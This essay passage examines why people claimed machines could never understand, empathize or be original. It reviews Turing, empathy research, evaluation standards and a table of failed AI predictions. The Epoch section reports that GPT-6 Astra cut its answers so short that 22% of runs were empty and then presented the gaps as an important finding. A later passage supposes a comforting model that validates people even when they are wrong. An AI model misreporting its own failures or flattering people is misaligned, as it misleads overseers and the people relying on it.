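Turing then described how people check for understanding in a viva voce, or oral examination, where an examiner questions candidates to find out whether they understand something or have only learned it by rote. He imagined one about a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Jefferson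 had called the signaling of emotion "an easy contrivance", but Turing doubted that Jefferson would say this of a machine that kept up such answers.

This is a good reply about understanding, because understanding a line of verse is largely being able to do things with it, such as explain why one word fits and another doesn't. An examiner who keeps inventing questions will soon exhaust a stock of memorized answers. In a BBC discussion in 1952, Turing and Newman said that a machine searching through stored material for its replies might take "thousands of millions of years", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Today's language models can handle questions like those about the summer's day, but they were probably trained on Turing's paper, so an examiner should use a different sonnet.

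The reply is weaker for feelings. We take a person's words about grief as evidence of grief partly because we know other people have bodies and lives like ours. A language model has learned from a vast number of human descriptions of grief, so it would write convincing ones whether or not it felt anything. *Can Machines Think* makes a similar point with an example from Locke and Descartes, in which we find a parrot that talks and argues like a man but hesitate to credit it with conscious thought.

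Turing admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he thought we could ask how well a machine would do in his imitation game without solving it. In the game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing could also accept that a mind needs emotions, since he thought machines might acquire them while being taught. His reply therefore shows that a machine's understanding can be tested much as a student's can, but it gives no test for feeling.

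In 1960 Jefferson called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions". That protest is easier to defend than the lecture's claim that no mechanism could feel. A good sonnet doesn't prove that the machine that wrote it felt anything, but no one has proved that machines can't feel.

### Empathy without feeling or cost

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) makes a similar argument about medicine. It argues that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", and that no improvement in engineering will change this. The authors accept that a machine may become very good at recognizing emotions, but point out that psychopaths can do that too. They define clinical empathy as imagining what an experience is like for a particular patient, guided by one's own emotional response.

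They cite research that links such empathy to three benefits. Patients drop hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and reveal more only if the doctor seems to respond to their worry. They are more likely to follow medical advice from a doctor they trust, and they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried about them. People who felt their doctor empathized while discussing a cancer diagnosis also cope with it better.

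Montemayor and colleagues think that giving empathy requires attention guided by a wish to help, but may not require any particular sensation. On their view, AI has no such wish, so if its words help someone, they do so by accident. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines have inner sensations.

But a method that worked only by accident would often fail with new patients, and experiments could reveal this. If a machine kept helping new patients, "by accident" could only mean that the machine had no motive, which might be true but wouldn't make it less reliable.

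The three benefits also depend on the patient feeling that someone empathizes. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a machine can produce them. Blind ratings of letters can't settle this, because none of the raters was deciding whether to tell a doctor about a symptom. Patients might open up to a machine only if they thought it was a person, and Montemayor and colleagues reject that kind of deception. They also object to calling a machine's feedback "empathy" even when patients know it comes from a machine, because health systems short of money might then lower their expectations of human staff. These are reasons not to use such a machine, but they aren't evidence that it wouldn't work.

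People rate a comforting message lower when they learn that an AI wrote it. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry (2023) gives two explanations for this label effect, which Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* The first is that people who know an AI wrote the message can't sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that because "AI entails no emotional or time cost", its empathy is no sign that the recipient matters to anyone.

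*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon, Perry and colleagues, 2024) points out that people have limited time and energy for other people's troubles and tend to save both for those close to them, while a chatbot would respond just as warmly to anybody. The paper describes most of its proposal as theoretical and leaves testing to future studies. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) adds that people value empathy as a sign of how someone will treat them later.

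The best reason to think that blind ratings miss something important is that they leave out the effort behind a person's support. When a friend drives two hours to sit with you in a hospital waiting room, the drive is evidence that they would come again. Better wording can't give a chatbot's message that kind of value. This argument is weaker for professionals, who are paid to listen, and weaker still for a crisis-line volunteer who will never speak to the caller again.

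Tagesson and Stenseke reply that attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which people who were told that a chatbot had caring motives found it more empathic. But the experiment shows only that beliefs affect ratings, not that the chatbot had those motives. They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more likely to hug a member of another group, and they doubt that the people hugged would have found the hugs less genuine for that reason. But a hug takes some of the hugger's time, whatever the hugger believes about empathy.

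Their best suggestion is an AI that would treat one person as more important than anyone else. This would provide the special treatment that Perry finds missing, but not the sacrifice. A company could also sell a million copies of it, each equally devoted to its own customer.

Many practical decisions don't require an answer to these questions. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) recommends asking which abilities a particular use needs instead of arguing about what true empathy is. *In praise of empathic AI* also leaves aside whether a model is really empathic and stresses that its words can make people feel heard. Other conditions on the process are easier to check than whether the model feels anything. One objection in *Why care resists coding* is that a machine that replaces a clinician isn't answerable to the patient as the clinician would be. Evaluators can check this in the laws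 and hospital rules that determine who answers for a mistake.

### When a different method matters

Some people accept that a machine's output is good but object to how the machine produced it. In 1950, Turing wrote that describing a method by which a machine could be kind or funny wouldn't impress the doubters, because any such method must be mechanical and would therefore seem "really rather base".

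*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls a modern version of this attitude "mechanistic chauvinism". This is the assumption that if a model matches people by a substantially different method, its success can't reflect a general ability.

They illustrate the mistake with addition. A model that has only memorized a giant table of sums lacks competence at addition, but a model that has learned a method that works for all numbers is competent, even if people use a different method.

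Suppose the table covers every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, which takes 10,000 entries. It gives the right answer for 57 + 68 but none for 457 + 68. Now take a method that few people would choose:

1. Add each column separately and ignore the carries.
2. Write the carries as a second number.
3. Add the two numbers in the same way, and repeat until there is nothing left to carry.

For 457 + 68, adding each column without carrying gives 415, and the carries make 110. Adding those gives 525, with nothing more to carry. The method looks odd, but it works for numbers of any length.

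Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and the models learned from human text, so one might argue that human thought is the only sensible standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they warn against including the physical machinery in the definition of an ability. If empathy requires a living body by definition, no experiment could show that a machine has it. Montemayor and colleagues come close to such a definition when they base empathy on "our biological conscious and unconscious mental experiences". Turing had made the same point about thinking in the BBC discussion, when he said that we aren't interested in the fact that the brain "has the consistency of cold porridge".

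A difference in method matters when it predicts failure on new cases. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe several examples. In one, researchers trained a model on taxi rides in Manhattan, and it learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly. When they introduced detours that were possible but unlikely, its performance collapsed, a problem that a test on ordinary rides would have missed. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets.

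In another example, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. Anyone who had mastered the rule should show a much smaller gap. Newer models that reason step by step before answering do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

Such failures don't show that machines in general can learn only shallow methods. In tests with the board game Othello, what a model learned depended on its training data. A model trained on random games passed tests of whether it had a coherent picture of the game, while one trained on championship games failed them. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest this is because random play covers far more of the possible positions.

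Anyone who objects to a model's method should therefore say which new cases the model will get wrong. This is possible for some of the abilities here. A model that comforts people by constantly validating them will probably also validate someone who is wrong. If a model persuades by supplying claims quickly, it loses its lead when it has to write slowly. If nobody can name such a case, the objection is about something other than ability, though it may still be important, such as whether the comfort comes from someone who cares.

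### Wanting a person

A preference claim can be true whatever a model scores on a test, because it is about the people who choose. Crowds watch sprinters even though motorcycles are faster, and that preference is not evidence that motorcycles are slow.

Some participants in the nine studies of human and AI labels were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply instead of taking a chatbot's, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a release from a group that supports the Hebrew University. That isn't evidence that chatbots write bad replies. Likewise, evaluators can tell whether people will switch to a model only from people's choices, not from the model's high ratings.

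### Honest refinements and moved goalposts

After an unwelcome result, people often change their criterion, as some of the fiction writers did when they learned that they had preferred a model's prose. This isn't always dishonest, because a surprising result can reveal that the old test measured the wrong thing. Three questions help to tell an honest refinement from a moved goalpost:

- **Did anyone state the criterion beforehand?** If it appears only after a machine has met the old one, its purpose may be to keep the machine out.
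- **Can anyone measure it?** If not, no result can count for or against the claim.
- **Do people meet it?** A standard that most people fail can't separate people from machines. One that people pass very easily may be too low to show that a machine has matched them.

Jefferson demanded felt emotion long before machines wrote good sonnets, and human poets presumably meet that demand, but nobody knows how to measure it. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out a different problem with the rule that whatever can't feel can't be empathic. The rule is stricter than the usual standard for doctors and nurses, because health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding.

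Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about analogies that is a better example of a skeptic's refinement. Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet. If it begins K, D, R, A, M, for example, the same rule turns KDR into KDM. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

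The new criterion is suspect because it came after the models' success. But it applies an older and widely accepted idea, that someone who understands a rule can use it on unfamiliar material. Researchers can score it exactly, and people did better on it than the models. It is therefore a legitimate refinement, though the conclusion is open to doubt. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models did poorly without a tool for running code. The models may have failed at counting rather than analogy.

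Enthusiasts can move the goalposts too, by lowering the standard. Many news reports said that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed Turing's test, but Proudfoot says it hadn't. The problem was the pass mark. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. If that forecast is used as the pass mark, a program can pass by fooling three interrogators in ten. The pose itself was within the rules, since Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks".

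The 30% mark is easy to measure and was published long beforehand, but Turing offered it only as a prediction of progress. In 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. The mark is also too low to show that a machine has matched people, because an interrogator who can't tell the machine from the person will be wrong half the time.

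## Do such claims really fail as often as it seems?

Nobody knows how often these claims fail, because nobody has kept a complete list of them. People retell the failures more often than the claims that still hold, because a confident expert who turned out to be wrong makes a better story.

This can make the failure rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 claims have failed, and people retell half of the failures but only one in twenty of the others. They will retell 20 failed claims and 3 others, so 87% of the retold claims will have failed.

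Claims that a machine will "never" do something add to the distortion, because they can only be settled by being proven wrong. "Not yet" claims can come true, but a machine's failure to do something is rarely news.

The ten claims below have clear dates, and most have a checkable criterion. Three are forecasts from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. The last two describe the present. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared models with the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its staff, and *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) compared them with paid freelancers.

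| Date | Claim | What would settle it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher: no program can play even amateur chess | A program beats an amateur | A program beat Dreyfus in 1967 |
| 1979 | Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Such a program beats the world champion | Wrong: Deep Blue did in 1997 |
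| 1997 | Piet Hut, an astrophysicist: computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | A program beats a top player | Far too slow: AlphaGo did in 2016 |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne: creative and social work is safe for a decade or two | Computers do such work | Wrong for some written work; the period ends by 2033 |
| 2016 | Surveyed researchers: machines will write good high school essays by about 2026 | An original essay that earns a high grade | Too slow: models could by 2023 |
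| 2016 | Surveyed researchers: machines will do research mathematics by about 2060 | Machines routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of top journals | Machines prove such theorems; choosing them is less clear |
| 2016 | Surveyed researchers: a machine will write a bestseller by about 2049 | A place on the New York Times list | Open |
| 2023 | Frey: generative AI suits sequels, not breakthroughs | A machine has a radically new idea | Wrong in mathematics; open in art |
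| 2026 | Hong: no model meets Epoch AI's staff standard | A model meets every requirement of a task | Holds |
| 2026 | Center for AI Safety: models fall short of professionals on most freelance projects | Judges find a model's work at least as good on most projects | Holds; the best model manages 15.8% |

Several of these claims are famous because they failed, so the share of failures in the table says little about such claims in general.

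### Chess and Go

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Eight years later, Dreyfus replied that no program could play even amateur chess. People often misreport this reply as a prediction that computers would never play good chess. AI researchers were delighted when Dreyfus then lost to a program called Mac Hack, but Dreyfus protested that the remark had only described the programs of 1965. Dreyfus was also right to doubt the schedule, since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years after Simon and Newell's prediction.

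Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions per second.

Hut had better grounds for pessimism about Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go, and the gap widens with every further move. This was a good reason to think that Deep Blue's method wouldn't work for Go. AlphaGo instead used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to pick out the few moves worth examining. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

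Frey and Osborne's *Generative AI and the Future of Work* reports that in 2023 an amateur convincingly beat a strong Go program. The amateur had used a computer to help prepare tactics that the program hadn't met in training. Hut's estimate was still wrong, but the result shows that a program can beat champions and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

### Frey and Osborne's safe havens

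In the same paper, Frey and Osborne reappraise their 2013 forecast. They recall that they "firmly believed" creative, social and unstructured manual work would stay safe "in the absence of major leaps". That condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone can call language models a major leap. But they ask whether they underestimated how soon automation would come, and they accept that chatbots can now do many things that used to require human social intelligence.

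AI has progressed unevenly on the nine abilities that Frey and Osborne expected to limit automation. Persuasion is no longer uniquely human in text chat, and models do well at recognizing feelings from written descriptions. Negotiation is less settled, but Frey and Osborne mention that Walmart already used AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. Models are good at writing comforting messages, but caring for others also includes washing and feeding people, which a chatbot can't do. The three physical abilities concern robots more than language models.

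In the reappraisal, they expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face work, long relationships and truly original ideas. This list is narrower than their earlier one and easier to defend, but they drew it up after the earlier one had failed. They also suggested that the language models of 2023 might be close to the limit of what such models could do, partly because training data and computing power might not grow much further, but that suggestion has aged badly.

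### A machine with a new idea

Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs". The reappraisal's reason is that AI does best when its developers know what to optimize, such as the score in a video game, and nobody can specify that for something entirely new. No obvious prompt would have led a machine to *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art in 1917.

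In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best division of a large network generally takes too long, so programmers settle for approximations. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as finding the best solution.

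The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent after looking at OpenAI's proof. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of representing information so that errors can be detected. She called the code "some crazy recursive construction", and it was neither of the two she named as the familiar options. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it.

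This was one expert's first impression, but Moshkovitz knew the earlier approaches well enough to recognize a new one. It is also close to the test Max Newman proposed in 1949, when he asked whether a machine could produce something as new as Gödel's paper.

The proof also shows a gap in Frey and Osborne's argument. A proof is either correct or not, so the goal can be exact even when nobody knows what kind of idea will reach it. A machine can therefore optimize for a correct proof and find a new construction in the process. Their argument is still persuasive for *Fountain*, because conceptual art has no such check.

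### What AI researchers expected

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences and so knew the field well. For each milestone, the table shows the median of the years by which respondents gave it an even chance of being reached.

The forecasts were much too cautious about mathematics. The criterion was demanding, since machines had to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Khot had posed the Unique Games Conjecture, so the proof of it met only the second requirement. But OpenAI released that proof with 371 other results, about 34 years before the median forecast date.

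The same researchers were too optimistic about robots folding laundry, so they were not simply biased against machines. Their median forecast was that a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

Their dates also depended on the wording of the question. They gave a median of 45 years until machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years until machines could take over every occupation on the same terms. The two answers should have been close, because an occupation consists of tasks. In a larger survey in 2023, the median for the first question was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the median a year before.

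### Where people still lead

Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Each task has a list of requirements for good work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements in October 2026, and that every result would have needed revision. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

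In November, Hong tested six models, including newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the full standard on any task.

Such an all-or-nothing criterion can make a lead look safer than it is. Imagine a task with ten requirements, each of which a model meets independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
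|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the table shows how steady improvement can lead to a sudden change in the verdict.

Evaluators also change the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Replacing easy tasks keeps a test informative, but if evaluators drop every task that models master, people will always be ahead on the tasks that remain.

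The Remote Labor Index offers a broader comparison, using commissioned freelance projects that range from jewelry design to animated advertisements. Judges compare a model's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. When the test came out, the best system did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, with the professionals still doing better on about 84%. Part of the rise may come from a better setup, in which a second AI criticized the work and the first revised it.

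According to the Center for AI Safety, projects that took people longer weren't harder for the models. The models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The time a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to whether they will stay better at it than AI.

Other leads have disappeared quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

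### Machines that arrived late

Confident predictions of machine success have failed too. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The freelance results show that his prediction still hadn't come true four decades after that deadline.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training radiologists and didn't have enough of them. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

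Hinton's advice combined a claim about an ability with a claim about a job. A program may read scans well without replacing radiologists, who also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Jobs can also disappear when no machine has the worker's abilities. Frey and Osborne point out that lamplighters lost their jobs even though nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Job counts are therefore poor evidence about what machines can do.

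### What to conclude about "never" and "when"

The known failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who says a machine will "never" do something without explaining what would stop it. Capable people felt sure that machines could not master chess or be original, so certainty is not a reliable sign that an ability is out of reach.

A convincing claim that machines will never do something has to hold for methods nobody has invented yet, and even a good explanation may cover only the known ones. Hut's point about the number of moves in Go was correct, but it didn't apply to a program that learned which moves to ignore.

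Some claims about what computers can't do have held up. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Faster computers and better AI haven't changed this. The Unique Games proof sets a similar limit, provided that certain problems have no fast solution, as most experts believe. But these limits apply to every step-by-step method, whether a person or a machine carries it out, so they don't show that people have an ability that machines lack.

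Past forecasts don't show when AI will gain the next ability either, because they have been wrong in both directions. Computers took 19 years to win at Go instead of the hundred Hut predicted, and forty to win at chess instead of the ten Herbert Simon predicted. Forecasters can still give probabilities that others can check later. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI a 10% chance of being able to transfer an article to two websites by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028, counting only results good enough to use in practice.

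Even people who follow the field closely can be surprised. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner in November 2026 where someone asked whether AI was still several years away from proving the hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and woke the next morning to news of the proof.

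## Why did people think these abilities were out of reach?

People who said that machines would never be kind or funny rarely explained why, as Turing noted in 1950. The evidence about their reasons is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from surveys and experiments conducted decades later with other people.

### The machines people had seen

Turing thought the claims came from "scientific induction", or drawing a general rule from many cases. Someone in 1950 had seen thousands of machines. They were ugly, and each did one narrow job but was useless for a slightly different one, so it was natural to conclude that all machines had to be like this. Turing compared this reasoning to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

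An old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows where the reasoning goes wrong. After $n$ failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success next time at

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 1,000 machines that can't tell a joke, the rule gives the next one a chance of about 0.1% of being able to tell one. But the rule assumes that the next machine is of the same kind as the others. A thousand looms, cars and typewriters are a few kinds of machine seen many times. The computer was a new kind, and if the observer had seen five kinds before it, the rule would give it a chance of one in seven.

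Turing also suggested that the old machines were so limited because most had very little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. Today's models hold billions of numbers, though storage wouldn't have been enough without a way to train them.

If Turing was right, people's expectations should depend on the machines they have seen. This seems to be true of experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey of machine learning researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They thought AI was still years away from being able to write a high school history essay.

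People generalize from what they see a model do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people judge where else a model might succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. These judgments were regular enough for a program to predict, but they weren't always right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

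People seem to lose more confidence in an AI when it fails at an easy task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people thought an AI was less accurate if it had failed at something easy than if it had failed at something hard. Judging ability this way is less reliable for AI than for people. Someone who can't add won't be able to do calculus, but a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still write a good condolence note.

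The same habit can make people expect too much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. Participants also tended to overestimate how well the AI would do compared with themselves. People therefore misjudge machines because they generalize from a few examples, and whether they expect too much or too little depends on which examples they have seen.

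### Words that seem to need a feeling

People may also have assumed that a machine would have to do these things the way people do. A person who comforts others well usually feels something for them, and a person who tells good jokes usually finds things funny. If so, a machine without feelings could do neither. Turing suspected this too, and wrote that claims about what machines will never do are often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness, his name for Jefferson's objection.

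Many people still make this assumption. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed American adults and AI researchers in May 2024. They asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. The following shares said that the task requires it:

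| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Compose evocative music | 46% | 27% |
| Run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Chat convincingly online | 31% | 21% |
| Write a bestseller | 26% | 16% |
| Compose a top 40 song | 24% | 13% |

Whether people think writing or music requires feeling seems to depend on the kind of work. In the survey, only about a quarter of the public thought a bestseller or a hit song required feeling, but about twice as many thought a complex book or evocative music did. The survey had no question about jokes.

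Most people also think that current AI feels nothing. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that 975 participants rated ChatGPT about as capable as a rock of feeling pleasure and pain. Anyone who believes this and thinks a good therapist needs feelings has to conclude that ChatGPT can't be as good as a skilled therapist.

However, these two beliefs lead only to the conclusion "not yet". In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's median estimates were a 60% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100 and a 25% chance that it never would. To conclude "never", someone must also believe, as Jefferson did, that no mechanism can feel.

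The survey doesn't show how much this assumption affects forecasts, because its questions about tasks weren't about what AI would be able to do by a given date. Some respondents may also have thought that a therapist, by definition, cares about patients. If so, they were making a process claim, which helpful replies from a chatbot could not contradict.

People reasonably assumed that machines couldn't write comforting letters, because only people had ever written them. Few foresaw that a machine could learn from those letters which words comfort people.

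Beliefs like this can also affect how people see the evidence. According to *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), readers' scores for the logic of a text depended mainly on whether they thought AI could reason, and less on the writing. One reader commented, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Readers who mark down a text because they think a machine wrote it will rate few machine texts as good, so they will see little evidence that could change their minds.

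The assumption about feelings leads people to expect in advance that AI will fail, whereas the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf criticize leads people to explain away a success after it happens.

### An idealized human

Some people may have held machines to a standard that humans themselves often fail to meet. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Buckner (2013) introduced the word "anthropofabulation" for this mistake in research on animals. It combines two biases. People define a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability counts, and they exaggerate what humans typically do.

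Buckner's main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have had some success at responding to what others can see when they compete, but have mostly failed when they have to cooperate. Skeptics say the successes don't count, because real theory of mind means reasoning abstractly about mental states in all sorts of situations. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading skeptic, concedes that people don't rely on such reasoning in most of their everyday dealings with each other.

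Buckner accepts studying people at their best but objects to treating their best as the only real form of an ability. As a remedy, Buckner recommends a rule from David Hume that requires researchers to be as skeptical about people as they are about animals. Hume complained that philosophers explained the mind by a subtlety of thought beyond animals and even beyond "children and the common people in our own species".

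In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner applies the idea to neural networks. Critics often complain that the networks need far too many examples. AlphaGo trained on over 160,000 recorded human games and then played more than 100 million against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that people also learn from more examples than common sense suggests. Critics who call neural networks black boxes also overlook how little people know about the causes of their own decisions.

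Turing made a similar point about originality when he asked who can be certain that their original work didn't simply grow from a seed planted by a teacher, or follow from well-known principles. Few people have ever done original work if it has to be free of such influences.

There is good evidence that people overrate themselves. Buckner cites research showing that people invent careful reasons for things they did on a whim and remember events that never happened. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, most people who consoled a chatbot thought they had clearly shown understanding, but the graders rarely agreed. Doctors on a public forum also got low empathy ratings, so it was a mistake to compare ChatGPT's forum answers with those of an attentive family doctor.

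But this evidence doesn't show whom Jefferson or the Topol Review had in mind when they wrote about human abilities. The participants who expected an AI to do better than themselves also show that people don't always favor their own side. And a high standard is sometimes right. Someone who says that no machine will be as funny as the best comedian has to compare machines with the best comedian. But it's a mistake to say that machines can't be funny and then count only the best comedians as funny.

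### The wish to be special

Turing called another source of resistance the "Heads in the Sand" objection. He wrote that we like to believe people are superior to the rest of creation, and that this feeling is probably strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. He didn't think the objection needed refuting and said consolation would be more appropriate.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of this idea. When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, they noticed that people kept turning the conversation to what AI couldn't do yet. Santoro said it was "as if we wanted to reassure ourselves that nothing had really changed". In 2023 they published five studies with 5,111 participants. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they went about it:

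1. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, feeling love and having relationships.
2. They checked the list with 200 people, who saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others.
3. They had about 800 other people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees.
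4. They asked these readers how essential each attribute is to being human.

People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human than those who had read about trees. In a later experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to downgrade the shared attributes, but this didn't happen. Readers considered logic just as essential as before.

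The studies measured what people value about being human, not what they think AI will be able to do. Someone may decide that humor is essential to human nature and still expect machines to become funny. The results would help explain the claims only if people who come to value an attribute more also become surer that machines will never have it, and the studies didn't test this. To test it directly, researchers could tell some people about advances in AI and then ask everyone to forecast whether AI will gain specific abilities.

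Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In three experiments with 920 people in total, participants who saw robots as more able to act on their own rated that ability as less essential to being human. A feeling that human distinctiveness was under threat accounted for this downgrading, which Santoro and Monin had looked for but not found.

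Other results fit the idea of self-protection less well. In a study by Oliver Jacobs and colleagues, summarized by pilyoung in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, 133 people rated minds before and after seeing ChatGPT answer difficult questions. Afterward, they gave higher ratings to their own ability to act and feel, which looks defensive, but they also rated the human mind as less unique. People who wanted above all to protect human uniqueness should have rated it at least as highly as before.

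A sense of threat doesn't always make people reject machines. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who were told that robots could have conscious minds saw them as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than people who were told they couldn't. Yet the first group expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff.

### Vague words and reassuring messages

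Some claims may have lasted because they were too vague to test. Buckner points out that researchers apply "theory of mind" differently to the same results, so more experiments don't settle their dispute. "Empathy" is also ambiguous. A speaker who says machines will never have empathy may mean that they will never feel sympathy, while an audience of nurses takes it to mean that machines will never do their jobs.

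Many of the claims come from people advising workers or students, who would like to hear that their skills are safe and may prefer speakers who tell them so. Even Monin, who had studied the wish for reassurance, told Simmons that there is a "whole slew of competencies" that AI won't take over and that people will value more. People could value those competencies more even if AI does take them over.

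The evidence for this explanation is mostly anecdotal. Showing which forecasts audiences reward would require comparing reassuring ones with alarming ones, and alarming ones clearly find readers too. For example, the law firm that told workers to acquire creative and social skills gave that advice under a title about 702 jobs at risk from robots.

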